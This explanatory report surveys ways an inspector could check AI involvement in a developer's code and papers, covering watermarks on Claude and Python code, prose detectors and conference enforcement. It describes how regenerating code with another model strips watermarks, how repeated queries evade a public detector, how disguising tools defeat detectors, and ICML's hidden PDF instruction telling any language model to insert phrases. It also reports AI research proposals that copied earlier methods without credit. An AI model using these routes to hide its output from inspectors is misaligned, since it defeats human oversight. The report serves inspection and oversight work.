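An inspector might want to check a vendor's claim that its model is watermarked. Desyatirikov tried this on Claude from the outside, by prompting it to write a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four words. Under a keyed watermark, changing the number should shift the choice in a consistent direction, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

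Ten versions of the test gave no positive result on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In a redesigned version, the probability of the preferred word varied by 0.57 across numbers for Fable, compared with 0.07 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Sonnet 5, two models that Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more than others, so the result was inconclusive under rules that Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark later showed a variation of 0.59.

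Some evidence suggests that the shift was the watermark. After Anthropic listed Haiku and Sonnet as marked, one of the two models developed a shift of the same size and pattern, without any refusals. Still, a negative result from such a test wouldn't prove that a model is unmarked.

Desyatirikov also found that a working watermark can escape the test when a model copies text from its prompt. SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the few tokens before it have already occurred in the output. In a variant that also checks the prompt for repeats, an open model's own text carried the mark, but text it copied from the prompt did not. Coding agents often read a file and write much of it back unchanged. If a vendor used this variant, the copied lines might carry no mark, which would be correct if a person had written them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

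### Marks added after the code is written

A program can also watermark finished code by choosing among equivalent ways of writing it. This works on any model's output without access to the model. The most developed scheme of this kind, published by Choi and colleagues in July 2026, hides a 24-bit identifier, such as "gpt4", in Python code.

The scheme encodes two bits in each variable name by choosing one of four naming conventions. For example, `num_val` might represent 00 and `NumVal` 10. It also uses eight pairs of equivalent code forms, and encodes one more bit wherever it chooses between the two forms in a pair. For instance, `num_val <= 1` could represent 0 and `1 >= num_val` could represent 1. These choices don't change what the program does.

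A typical file of about 94 lines has 21 suitable variables and 22 places where the code could take more than one form, which together can hold 64 bits. The scheme adds eight check bits to the 24-bit identifier, making 32, and uses the key to scatter two copies of each bit across the file. The detector takes a majority vote between the copies. If an edit changes one copy, the vote is tied and the detector treats that bit as missing. The check bits can almost always restore up to three missing bits.

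Choi and colleagues tested the scheme on 1,750 files of contest-style code, some written by people and some by models. The detector recovered the identifier from every marked file and raised no false alarms, either on unmarked files or with the wrong key. Based on this test alone, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.17%. The theoretical false-alarm rate is far lower, about one in 17 million for a given identifier, because unmarked code would have to match all 24 bits by chance.

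They then measured how much of the mark survived four levels of edits:

| Level of edit | What changes | Identifiers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Spacing, comments, order of imports | All, by design |
| Syntactic | Names and the arrangement of statements | 97.6% after eight renamings in medium-sized files |
| Structural | One kind of equivalent form throughout the file | 30% to 97%, depending on the form |
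| Algorithmic | Everything, because another model regenerates the code | 0% to 1.6% with four capable models |

The second and third rows use the version with the most check bits. Survival also depends heavily on file size. In short files with fewer check bits, only 1.6% of identifiers survived eight renamings, while in the longest files almost all did. Very small files can't hold the identifier.

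A fifth, weaker model left 32.8% of the identifiers readable, but only because it often failed to rewrite everything. Choi and colleagues prove that no mark made only of such choices can survive a rewriter whose output depends solely on what the program does. Real models also see the original text and may keep parts of it, so they approach this limit to different degrees, and all four capable models came very close to it.

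The regenerated code would still be AI-written, and if the second model had its own watermark, the inspector could find that one instead. Removing the first watermark prevents attribution to the first model, but it hides AI involvement only if the second model has no watermark or one too weak to detect.

### Attempts to survive rewriting

Several newer watermarks are designed to survive heavier edits. *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a code model to produce marked code and trains a detector alongside it. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks finished code and is trained against a model that repeatedly rewrites the code to remove the mark.

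*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) adds the watermark during generation. In most such schemes, the neighboring tokens determine which part of the message each token carries, so renaming a variable can scramble the message. SynMark instead uses a learned representation of the code generated so far, which should change less when variables are renamed. *CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite code in equivalent forms, then recovers the message by comparing the marked code with the original.

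Their designers' own tests give the following results. Guessing would get 50% of the bits right.

| Scheme | Change to the code | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaRL | Refactoring by models with 3 and 7 billion parameters | AUROC 0.73 and 0.90 on two test sets | 0.68–0.70 and 0.82–0.88 |
| RoCoMark | Rewriting by five models, including GPT-5.5 | AUROC about 0.97 on one test set | 0.742 on average |
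| SynMark | Renaming every identifier | 87–89% of bits correct | 82–84% |
| SynMark | Structural edits | 80% of bits correct | 64% |
| CLASP | Rewriting by GPT-4o | 98–99.7% of bits correct | 77–83% |

RoCoMark's average AUROC of 74.2% falls between SWaRL's results on its two test sets, although RoCoMark's test was much harder. SWaRL's rewriters were small models, and Choi and colleagues found that a weak rewriter leaves far more of a watermark intact than a capable one. *SynMark* does not aim to withstand complete regeneration, and it tests the same families of edits that it used in training. All of these tests use short functions or contest problems, and Javidnia and colleagues say that watermarking a whole repository remains unexplored.

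RoCoMark is the most informative for an inspector because its rewriters were recent and it reports false alarms. After one of its five rewriters had altered the code, it caught 46.4% of marked samples and wrongly flagged 4.6% of unmarked ones, so a flag would multiply the odds that a sample is marked by about ten. In the earlier folder of 500 AI files and 9,500 human ones, it would flag about 232 AI files and 440 human ones. Its precision would be about 35%, even if every AI file had carried the mark.

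False alarms are common because RoCoMark's message has only four bits. Random code would match all four one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time, and training reduced that only a little. RoCoMark can therefore survive a rewrite, but it loses most of the protection against false accusations that made watermarks attractive. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with up to eight bits, which would make chance matches rarer, but the share of bits decoded correctly fell to 91% even without rewriting.

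SynMark's percentages measure accuracy per bit. If errors are independent, 82% accuracy gives only about a 21% chance of reading all eight bits correctly, and 64% gives about 3%. The paper also tests recovery only on code that is expected to carry a mark, so it doesn't show how often the detector would find a message in human-written code.

CLASP requires a store of the original, unmarked code for comparison, so a model vendor would have to keep everything its model writes. The vendor could then search that store for code similar to the inspector's file, much as with the session logs discussed earlier, and might not need the watermark.

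### The cost to working code

A watermark that changes which tokens the model writes can break the program. Researchers usually measure this with Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt.

Studies differ on how much watermarking damages code. In Javidnia and colleagues' test on the HumanEval problems, the green-list method reduced Pass@1 from 55% to 31%, and SWEET reduced it to 42%. Lin and colleagues tested the same two methods on the same problems with a different small model and found no loss. Pass@1 was 54% with the green-list method and 55% with SWEET, compared with 53% without a mark. But their green-list detector caught only 24% of the complete answers. The strength of the mark probably explains much of the difference, since a stronger push toward green tokens is easier to detect and more likely to cause mistakes.

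SynMark avoids changing the model's choices at many syntax-sensitive positions. It lowered Pass@1 from 40% to 37% on one model and from 35% to 27% on another, while four other schemes lowered the second model's score to 16% or less. SWaRL raised Pass@1 slightly on HumanEval, but its training also rewarded working code, so the improvement doesn't show that the watermark itself is harmless.

A vendor that sells a coding agent is unlikely to accept even the smaller losses. It would probably choose a mark too weak to affect the code noticeably, and the inspector would then need long files to detect it. According to Android Authority, Anthropic says its mark won't affect the quality of Claude's responses.

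Watermarks added after the code is generated do much less damage. Code watermarked by RoCoMark still passed its tests more than 99.7% of the time. These watermarks are more likely to make code harder to read. Choi and colleagues' scheme can leave four naming conventions in one Python file, which most teams' style rules would reject. An engineer who cleaned up the names for code review would damage the watermark without knowing it was there.

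### Who holds the key

Running the detector requires the key, but anyone who has the key can also tell which choices carry the mark and can add the mark to human code to make it look AI-written. Choi and colleagues therefore assume that vendors keep their keys private and register them with a detection service. An employer or a court would send in a file, and the service would try every vendor's key in under a second.

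Keeping the key secret only partly protects a public detector. A person with unlimited access could keep editing a file and checking it until the detector no longer found a watermark. Choi and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries for each file, refusing near-duplicates and logging requests. They say these measures make evasion harder but may not prevent it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues allow for either a public or a private detector, so a vendor can choose based on whether it cares more about outside checking or secrecy.

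A private detector creates a problem when the company under inspection is an AI developer. Its engineers mostly use its own models, so it would hold the key to the most relevant watermark and could run the test on its own code. An inspector would need either a copy of the key or a way to check the detector. The inspector could, for example, supervise the generation of some marked files, mix them with files known to be human-written, and see whether the detector can separate them. This would also give the inspector error rates for the relevant kind of code, which none of the published tests provide.

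### Models that leave no mark

Green-list and tournament watermarks work at the sampling step, when a program picks the next token from the model's probabilities, and they leave the model's weights unchanged. A vendor that runs a model on its own computers controls that step, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model does the sampling themselves and can leave out the watermark. SWaRL trains its watermark into the weights, but Javidnia and colleagues designed and tested it for a model that users can reach only through its owner's service.

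An AI developer can also run its own unreleased models without a watermark. Anthropic's support page describes marks on Claude's products and API, but a limit on AI-driven research would apply mainly to what a developer's researchers run internally. A rule could require watermarking for internal use too, but the inspector would then have to verify the sampling software as well as the code it produced.

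A missing watermark, like a missing trailer, is therefore weak evidence of human authorship. If half of a company's AI-written files came from marked models and the detector caught half of those, finding no mark in a file would lower the odds that AI wrote it by only about a quarter.

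## AI-written papers, reviews and experiment designs

Inspectors may also have papers, internal reports and experiment plans to check. The best commercial detectors rarely flag prose written without AI and catch nearly all plain AI prose, so they work much better on papers than the classifiers described earlier work on code. They miss more AI prose when a model imitates a particular author, and they often flag human work that an AI has only polished. They also analyze wording, whereas a limit on AI-driven research would depend mainly on who chose the experiments.

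### How commercial detectors judge prose

The research group Epoch AI describes how three widely used detectors work. Pangram is a neural network trained on human and AI text. Its makers find human texts that it mislabels as AI and train it further on those, to push its false positive rate toward zero. Originality.ai is also a trained classifier. GPTZero relies on perplexity, which is how surprising the word choices are, and burstiness, which is how much that surprise varies through the text. Perplexity is closely related to the likelihood statistics that failed on recent AI code.

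NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference that used Pangram on its submissions, explains that the program splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI text. Pangram flags every window above 0.75, and the paper's score is the share of windows flagged. A 6,000-word paper might have 20 windows, so 15 flags would give it a score of 75%. A score of 100% doesn't mean that an AI wrote every word, because a flagged window can contain sentences written by a person.

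Pangram's detector gives a score without reasons. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, Pangram's founder has called the system a black box whose verdicts nobody can trace. An accused author therefore has no specific finding to respond to.

Technical writing is hard to judge partly because its conventions leave authors less choice in how they write. Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025), in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, point out that specialized vocabulary and structured explanations can make human writing about computing look like a model's. They gave three general chatbots 25 human texts from before 2020 and asked who had written each one. GPT-4 Turbo attributed 22 of them to AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro eight and Claude Sonnet 4 seven, and the chatbots' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. The test was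 small and those models are now old, but the results are a good reason not to settle a dispute by asking a chatbot.

Purpose-built detectors seem to miss more of the AI text in scientific prose. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that detector scores on paper abstracts rose with the share of long and academic words and fell with the share of numbers and symbols. Machine learning papers have plenty of both, so it isn't obvious whether a detector would score them higher or lower.

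### Two tests with different conclusions

The most critical recent study of commercial detectors was done for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), Layton, Traynor and colleagues collected about 6,000 papers from leading security conferences held before ChatGPT and had language models write a counterpart to each. They then ran the five most popular commercial detectors on both sets.

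False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, which on 6,000 human papers means anywhere from about three false accusations to more than 4,000. Miss rates ranged from 0.3% to 99.6%. The detector with the lowest false positive rate may not have the lowest miss rate, since a detector that passes almost everything has few false positives but a very high miss rate. Two of the five detectors, however, performed well on both sets.

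The researchers then slightly changed the vocabulary of the AI-written papers. This made the detectors so much less reliable that the university calls them basically useless after the change, and the researchers concluded that such tools are poorly suited to high-stakes decisions.

Epoch AI's test used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all from before 2022 and split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote 297 passages from a basic prompt of a few words and another 297 imitating a particular author's style.

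| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Human scientific passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Style-imitating scientific passages missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The zeros for scientific writing come from only 165 passages, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.8%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than that, because each author supplied five passages. Misses on scientific writing also varied a lot by model. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, but only four of Claude's 33. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

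The two sets of results are largely consistent: both studies found that good detectors work well on unaltered text and less well on altered text. Most of the difference in tone comes from what each study emphasizes. The Florida ranges include the weakest of five products, while Epoch AI tested three, two of which produced no false positives. The Florida researchers also asked whether a detector's result should decide someone's career, and a detector that fails after a small change in vocabulary is too unreliable for that.

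Genre matters too. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reported that Pangram made essentially no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. The study's 1,992 passages came from six everyday genres, such as news, novels and restaurant reviews. They did not include scientific writing, where Epoch AI found most of the misses.

A pass from one of the better text detectors is stronger evidence of human authorship than a pass from a code classifier, but how much stronger depends on whether somebody altered the text. If Pangram misses a quarter of the AI text and flags no human text, a pass multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 0.25, so odds of nine to one fall to a little over two to one. If nobody altered the text, a pass would come close to clearing the author.

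*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors and applied the same edits to human and AI text, since people also run their writing through grammar checkers and formatters. Text length and the choice of AI model changed the results more than any of the edits, and false accusations were concentrated in short texts. Judging a one-paragraph experiment note is therefore riskier than judging a full paper.

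### Writers working in a second language

The widely repeated warning that detectors discriminate against non-native English writers dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. As Schnell recounts in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written on average. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and only two essays passed every detector. After an AI had reworked the essays, the detectors flagged only 11.6% on average, even though AI had now actually been involved.

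One likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. Schnell cautions that the 2023 results don't necessarily apply to current systems. Newer measurements suggest the results depend almost entirely on which detector is used.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors at their default settings on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. Each manuscript was paired with the version that a professional human editor had returned. The table shows the false positive rates of five of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which Park and colleagues treat as free of AI.

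| Detector | Original manuscript | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A detector that flags every manuscript would presumably flag native speakers' papers too, so the highest rates probably reflect a badly chosen threshold rather than the authors' first language. The study had no native speakers for comparison, so it can't measure bias directly. It shows that human editing alone can change a detector's verdict, and that the same edits move different detectors' results in opposite directions.

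The best commercial detector, Pangram 4, looks much fairer. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had a false positive rate of 0.0%, to one decimal place, on 3,909 essays by English learners and on each of four collections of human peer reviews (8,498 reviews in all). The learners' essays are not research papers, but these rates are far below the 61.3% reported in 2023.

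### Human prose that an AI has polished

The unfairness may now come from how detectors treat AI editing, which people writing in a second language have more reason to use. Karr and colleagues took 642 published abstracts from four fields, including computer science, and had Gemini 3 Flash rework them in three ways. The figures below are for the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before modern language models existed.

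| What the model did | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Improved the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| Improved the abstract with the full paper at hand | 80% | 45% |
| Wrote a new abstract from the paper | 97% | 84% |

Humans did all the research behind these abstracts, so if a rule lets authors use AI to improve their English, most of Pangram's flags in the second row would be false accusations. The researchers then passed the texts through a commercial tool that disguises AI writing, and the two detectors flagged about 4% or less of the AI-worded versions. An author who openly follows a rule that allows polishing could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who breaks a stricter rule and hides it.

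The prompt was to improve the prose and make at least some changes, so this was more than a grammar check. But lighter edits can also trigger flags. In Rajendhran and colleagues' tests, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human student essays after a model made minor corrections, and 94.3% after a model rewrote them without changing the content.

This makes flags on recent papers hard to interpret. Pangram flagged 9.6% of the computer science abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 6.0%. Some of the flagged abstracts may have been written by AI, some may have been written by people who used AI to fix their English, and some may have involved no AI.

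### How three conferences enforced their rules

In 2026, three of the largest machine learning conferences had to make decisions based on this kind of evidence, and each did so differently.

| Conference | What it checked | Main method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews | Detectors, plus a search for invented references | Flags served only as advice; confirmed invented references led to rejection |
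| NeurIPS, position papers | 969 submissions | Pangram | 178 papers rejected, authors of 123 more asked for evidence |
| ICML | Reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI | Hidden instructions in the submitted papers | 795 reviews removed, 497 papers rejected |

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, ran two detectors on every review. When both labeled a review as entirely AI-generated, ICLR notified the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a group of papers. The chair could weigh the flag alongside other signs of a poor review. For papers, ICLR had announced in November 2025 that it would use detectors to decide which ones to examine, but would act only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to papers that don't exist.

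Invented references are useful evidence because anyone can check them. ICLR's program extracted each paper's references and looked them up in bibliographic databases. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper before the conference rejected it. An invented reference shows that the authors cited something they hadn't read, which ICLR's rules forbid however it happened, but it doesn't prove that an AI wrote the paper.

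Pangram labeled 15,899 of the ICLR reviews, or 21%, fully AI-generated. ICLR's caution makes sense because even a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 60 of the remaining 60,000.

NeurIPS relied on the detector much more heavily. Its position paper track, for papers that argue for a view, required authors to write the final text themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. With Pangram's usual windows, 273 of the 969 submissions scored 100%. As a control, the organizers ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and all scored below 50%.

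The organizers then switched to windows of about 100 words, to avoid flagging long stretches of text because of a little AI wording. This cut the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. They rejected 77 papers scoring at least 90%, and another 79 scoring at least 80% whose authors had other rejected papers or had submitted several single-author papers. They also rejected 22 papers scoring at least 50% whose authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

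That last rule is hard on honest authors, because someone who used no AI and said so would normally have no appeal if their paper scored 55%. But authors whose papers scored between 80% and 90% (123 papers) could appeal by supplying the paper's version history.

The evidence that Pangram would not flag permitted editing was also limited. The organizers took ten passages of 100 words, had GPT-5.5 edit them in various ways, and found that Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. No flags in ten passages is compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 26%. The result is also hard to reconcile with those for polished abstracts and corrected essays, although those tests used other versions of Pangram and longer texts. A paper reaches the thresholds only if most of its windows are flagged, which gives some protection, but if an author had an AI polish the whole paper, every window would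 have had the same risk of being flagged.

### Hidden instructions at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) avoided detectors of this kind altogether. Reviewers worked under one of two policies, and those under the stricter one had agreed to use no AI at all. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the conference checked on them:

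1. The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each submitted paper, they drew two phrases at random.
3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review.
4. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

The dictionary allows more than 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer who never saw the instruction is very unlikely to use the right two phrases. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one of the reviews under the strict policy at 0.0001. This error rate comes mostly from a random draw, as it does with a keyed watermark but not with a statistical detector, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer's writing style or first language.

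The method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected their 497 papers. ICML also dropped 51 reviewers for using AI in more than half of their reviews.

The method misses many cases in exchange for this certainty. Most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but the method works only if a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and keeps the phrases in the result. The trick was also publicly known for nearly the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases.

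A match shows that the reviewer used a model at some point, but not how much of the review the model wrote. That was enough to enforce a complete ban on using models. An inspector couldn't use the method on finished papers, because someone has to hide the instruction before the writing starts.

### Separating the ideas from the wording

As with code, a paper's ideas and wording can come from different sources. A prose detector used to enforce a rule about AI-driven research would probably wrongly flag a researcher's own experiment that a model wrote up, and miss a model's experiment that a researcher wrote up.

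Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to judge whether a document's ideas came from a human or an AI. A language model first reduces the document to an outline, in which each item has a role, such as "claim" or "evidence", and a short description. For training, another model paraphrases the outline to remove the author's wording. A classifier then learns from about 842,000 such outlines to predict whether Pangram labeled the original document as human or AI. Using these labels assumes that a human or AI that wrote the whole document usually supplied its ideas too.

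The table shows how often each detector's verdict matched the source of the ideas.

| Source of ideas | Source of wording | IdeaLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| AI | AI | 91.1% | 97.3% |
| Human | AI | 94.7% | 43.8% |
| AI | Human | 68.0% | 8.0% |

Pangram does not judge ideas, so its low scores in the last two rows come from using it for the wrong task, not from a fault in the product.

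Another experiment varied the human contribution by having models write documents from human plans that ranged from a bare topic to a full outline. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents written from a topic alone and 6.8% of those written from a full outline. When the plans came from AI documents instead, it flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so the length of the plan alone does not explain the difference. IdeaLens also did well on Karr and colleagues' abstracts, flagging 8.2% of those a model had generated from a human abstract, while Pangram 4 flagged 96.4%.

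The last row of the table matters most to an inspector but has the least evidence. It is based on 50 short stories that 17 computer science students and faculty wrote from AI outlines, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 79%. When IdeaLens was given the stories instead of outlines of them, it detected only 6%, perhaps because the human writers had added details.

The verdicts can also be unstable for documents near the threshold, where five outlines of the same text led to the same verdict only 52.5% of the time. IdeaLens detected between 51% and 79% of stories by four newer models, compared with 97% of those by older models.

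Rajendhran and colleagues also found that the classifier associates AI with details that could apply to anything, numbers without a comparison, and claims that go beyond the evidence. It associates people with sources a reader could look up, and with costs and unsolved problems. These cues could be misleading in research plans. A proposal to remove one component at a time and measure the effect is generic whoever makes it, so IdeaLens might flag routine human plans. It might also mistake an AI plan based on a company's own failed runs for a human one.

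### Research ideas after rewording

Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, tested machine learning research ideas directly. They took 846 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2021 and had a language model state the problem each paper addressed. Models then proposed solutions to the same problems. To remove obvious differences in format, the same model summarized both the human paper and the AI proposal in three paragraphs. Four more rounds of paraphrasing followed.

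The best classifier, BigBird, read the research problem as well as the idea. These are its macro F1 scores on equal numbers of human and AI ideas, where guessing would score about 50:

| Round | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| First summary | 92.3 |
| Second | 83.4 |
| Third | 70.9 |
| Fourth | 65.1 |
| Fifth | 63.2 |

The other classifiers ended between 49.9 and 62.7. Training on all the rounds together helped only slightly.

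Much of the classifiers' early success came from vocabulary. A simple logistic regression scored 77 on the first summaries, and words such as "hybrid", "adaptive" and "dynamically" were strong signs of AI authorship. As paraphrasing removed those words, the classifiers had fewer cues. Each round of paraphrasing may also have removed some of the idea itself, so part of the decline may reflect lost content.

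Even the first score may overstate how well a classifier can tell AI ideas from human ones. The human ideas came from the opening pages of finished papers, written by people who already knew what had worked, while the AI ideas were untested proposals. The classifier could partly have learned to tell a completed project from a plan, and that difference would be missing when an inspector compares human plans with AI plans.

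The apparent conflict with IdeaLens, which kept working on paraphrased outlines, may come from differences in data and paraphrasing. IdeaLens had hundreds of times more training examples, and its outlines typically kept a dozen or more separate points and were paraphrased once instead of four times. Its documents were also mostly ordinary web pages, and the AI-written ones may have had little substance. Technical ideas that answer the same narrow question are probably harder to tell apart.

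Evidence on human readers is even scarcer. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe an earlier experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI research proposals as more novel than human ones. The experts scored the proposals' quality and didn't guess who wrote them, so the experiment gives no error rate for detecting AI authorship. The result does suggest that an inspector shouldn't expect AI proposals to stand out as unoriginal.

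### Copied ideas in AI proposals

Gupta and Pruthi suspected that some of that novelty was not real. They asked 13 experts in language processing to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to search for the sources. The documents included 36 new proposals, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates the research process from idea to paper.

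The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches existing work point for point). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. For every document that scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed copying in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% when it included cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors.

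Automated checks were little help. The system that generated the new proposals already searched for similar papers and discarded matches, but this removed only about 1% of its proposals. Gupta and Pruthi also had a model disguise the methods of 480 known papers as new proposals. They found the automated tools they tried, including the commercial service Turnitin, inadequate for identifying the originals.

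Copying is a reason to distrust a proposal, but it isn't yet evidence that an AI wrote it, because the experts didn't search human proposals with the same suspicion. People also reinvent methods or borrow them without credit. If experts would find copying in 24% of human proposals too, finding it would not change the odds of AI authorship. The new proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the rate for current systems could be quite different.

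### Experiment designs

There is the least evidence on experiment designs. At an AI developer, an experiment plan may be a few lines in a chat, a table of planned runs, or a file that lists learning rates and model sizes. None of these studies tested such material. IdeaLens trained on documents of at least 500 words, and Shahriar and colleagues used summaries of general approaches rather than the choice of runs, controls and measurements.

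The closest test material is a collection of research proposals and reviews in Rajendhran and colleagues' benchmarks. Of its 649 documents, 504 are expert reviews, so at most 145 are proposals. The collection also includes papers that people wrote after carrying out a model's idea, which would be the most important kind to detect under a limit on AI-driven research. Rajendhran and colleagues treat the ideas in those papers as mixed and give them no correct label, because the people who carried out the work added their own ideas.

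A better classifier would not solve that problem. A model might suggest ten experiments, a researcher might pick two and change one, and the model might then revise the plan after the first results. Rajendhran and colleagues note that chat logs can sometimes show who first made a point. When people and models repeatedly revise each other's ideas, it is unclear how finely to divide the credit.

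## From judging one file to estimating the AI share of thousands

An inspector who can't tell whether an AI wrote a particular file may still be able to estimate how much of a company's code is AI-written. A detector's chance errors largely average out over thousands of files, so an inspector who knows the detector's error rates can correct the total number of flags. Researchers have estimated AI use in scientific papers and public code this way, but their estimates of the same quantity can differ by a factor of two.

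### The limit for a single file

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can separate AI text from human text. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV), which measures how different the two kinds of text are. Imagine every possible test that either flags a text or passes it. For each test, take the share of AI texts it flags minus the share of human texts it flags. TV is the largest difference that any test achieves. It is 0 if AI and human texts have exactly the same distribution, and 1 if some test separates them perfectly. The limit is

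AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, however the detector is trained. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

By the definition of TV, a detector's true positive rate also can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV, and this limit is more useful to an inspector. At a TV of 0.2 and a 1% false positive rate, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI files. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

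The proof applies to any two sources of text, so it also covers code. Nobody knows TV for real code, because it depends on every possible test, including ones nobody has invented. Existing detectors can only give a minimum for it. Xu and colleagues' detector caught about 48% of AI-involved files at a 1% false positive rate, so TV was at least 0.47 for that mix of files. For files in which a model had only filled gaps, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.10.

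AI code in real projects may be harder to distinguish from human code than AI code in test files. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written code with older code from the same repositories, matched by language, location and length. On more than 50 measures, the differences were much smaller than earlier laboratory studies had found. This doesn't prove that TV is small, because a classifier can combine many weak cues or use cues the study didn't measure. The study also identified AI code by comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", and programmers who leave such comments may not be typical.

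### What more files add

The limit is much less discouraging when the inspector has many texts. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that a detector can judge a whole collection at once. If the texts are either all human or all AI, the TV between human and AI collections approaches 1 as the number of texts grows.

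Suppose a test flags 60% of AI-written files and 40% of human-written files. A flag is weak evidence that AI wrote a particular file. But among 100 independent files, the test would flag about 60 on average if AI wrote them all and about 40 if people did. If an inspector calls the collection AI-written whenever the test flags more than 50 files, the inspector will be wrong less than 3% of the time, whether AI or people wrote it.

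Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of texts needed grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − target AUROC))

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. As long as TV is above zero, some number of texts will be enough.

This result assumes that one source wrote everything, but a company's code is usually a mixture. If 5% of the files are AI-written, the TV between that mixture and purely human code is 5% of the TV between AI and human code. Distinguishing the mixture from human code then takes about 400 times as many files, or 40,000 instead of 100 in the example.

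The files also need to be independent. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second version of the result, which shows that more texts are needed when they are related. In the extreme case, 100 copies of one file provide no more information than one.

### Correcting the flag rate

To estimate the AI share of a mixture, an inspector can work backward from the share of files the detector flags. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, derive the correction. Flags come from AI files that the detector catches and human files that it wrongly accuses, so

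flag rate = true positive rate × AI share + false positive rate × (1 − AI share)

Solving for the AI share gives

AI share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a 48% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 2,450 of a company's 10,000 files. The estimated AI share is (0.245 − 0.01)/(0.48 − 0.01), or 50%.

If the files are independent and the error rates are right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. With eight files from one engineer, it would be about 63 points. The method therefore works for a large company but not for judging one engineer from a handful of files.

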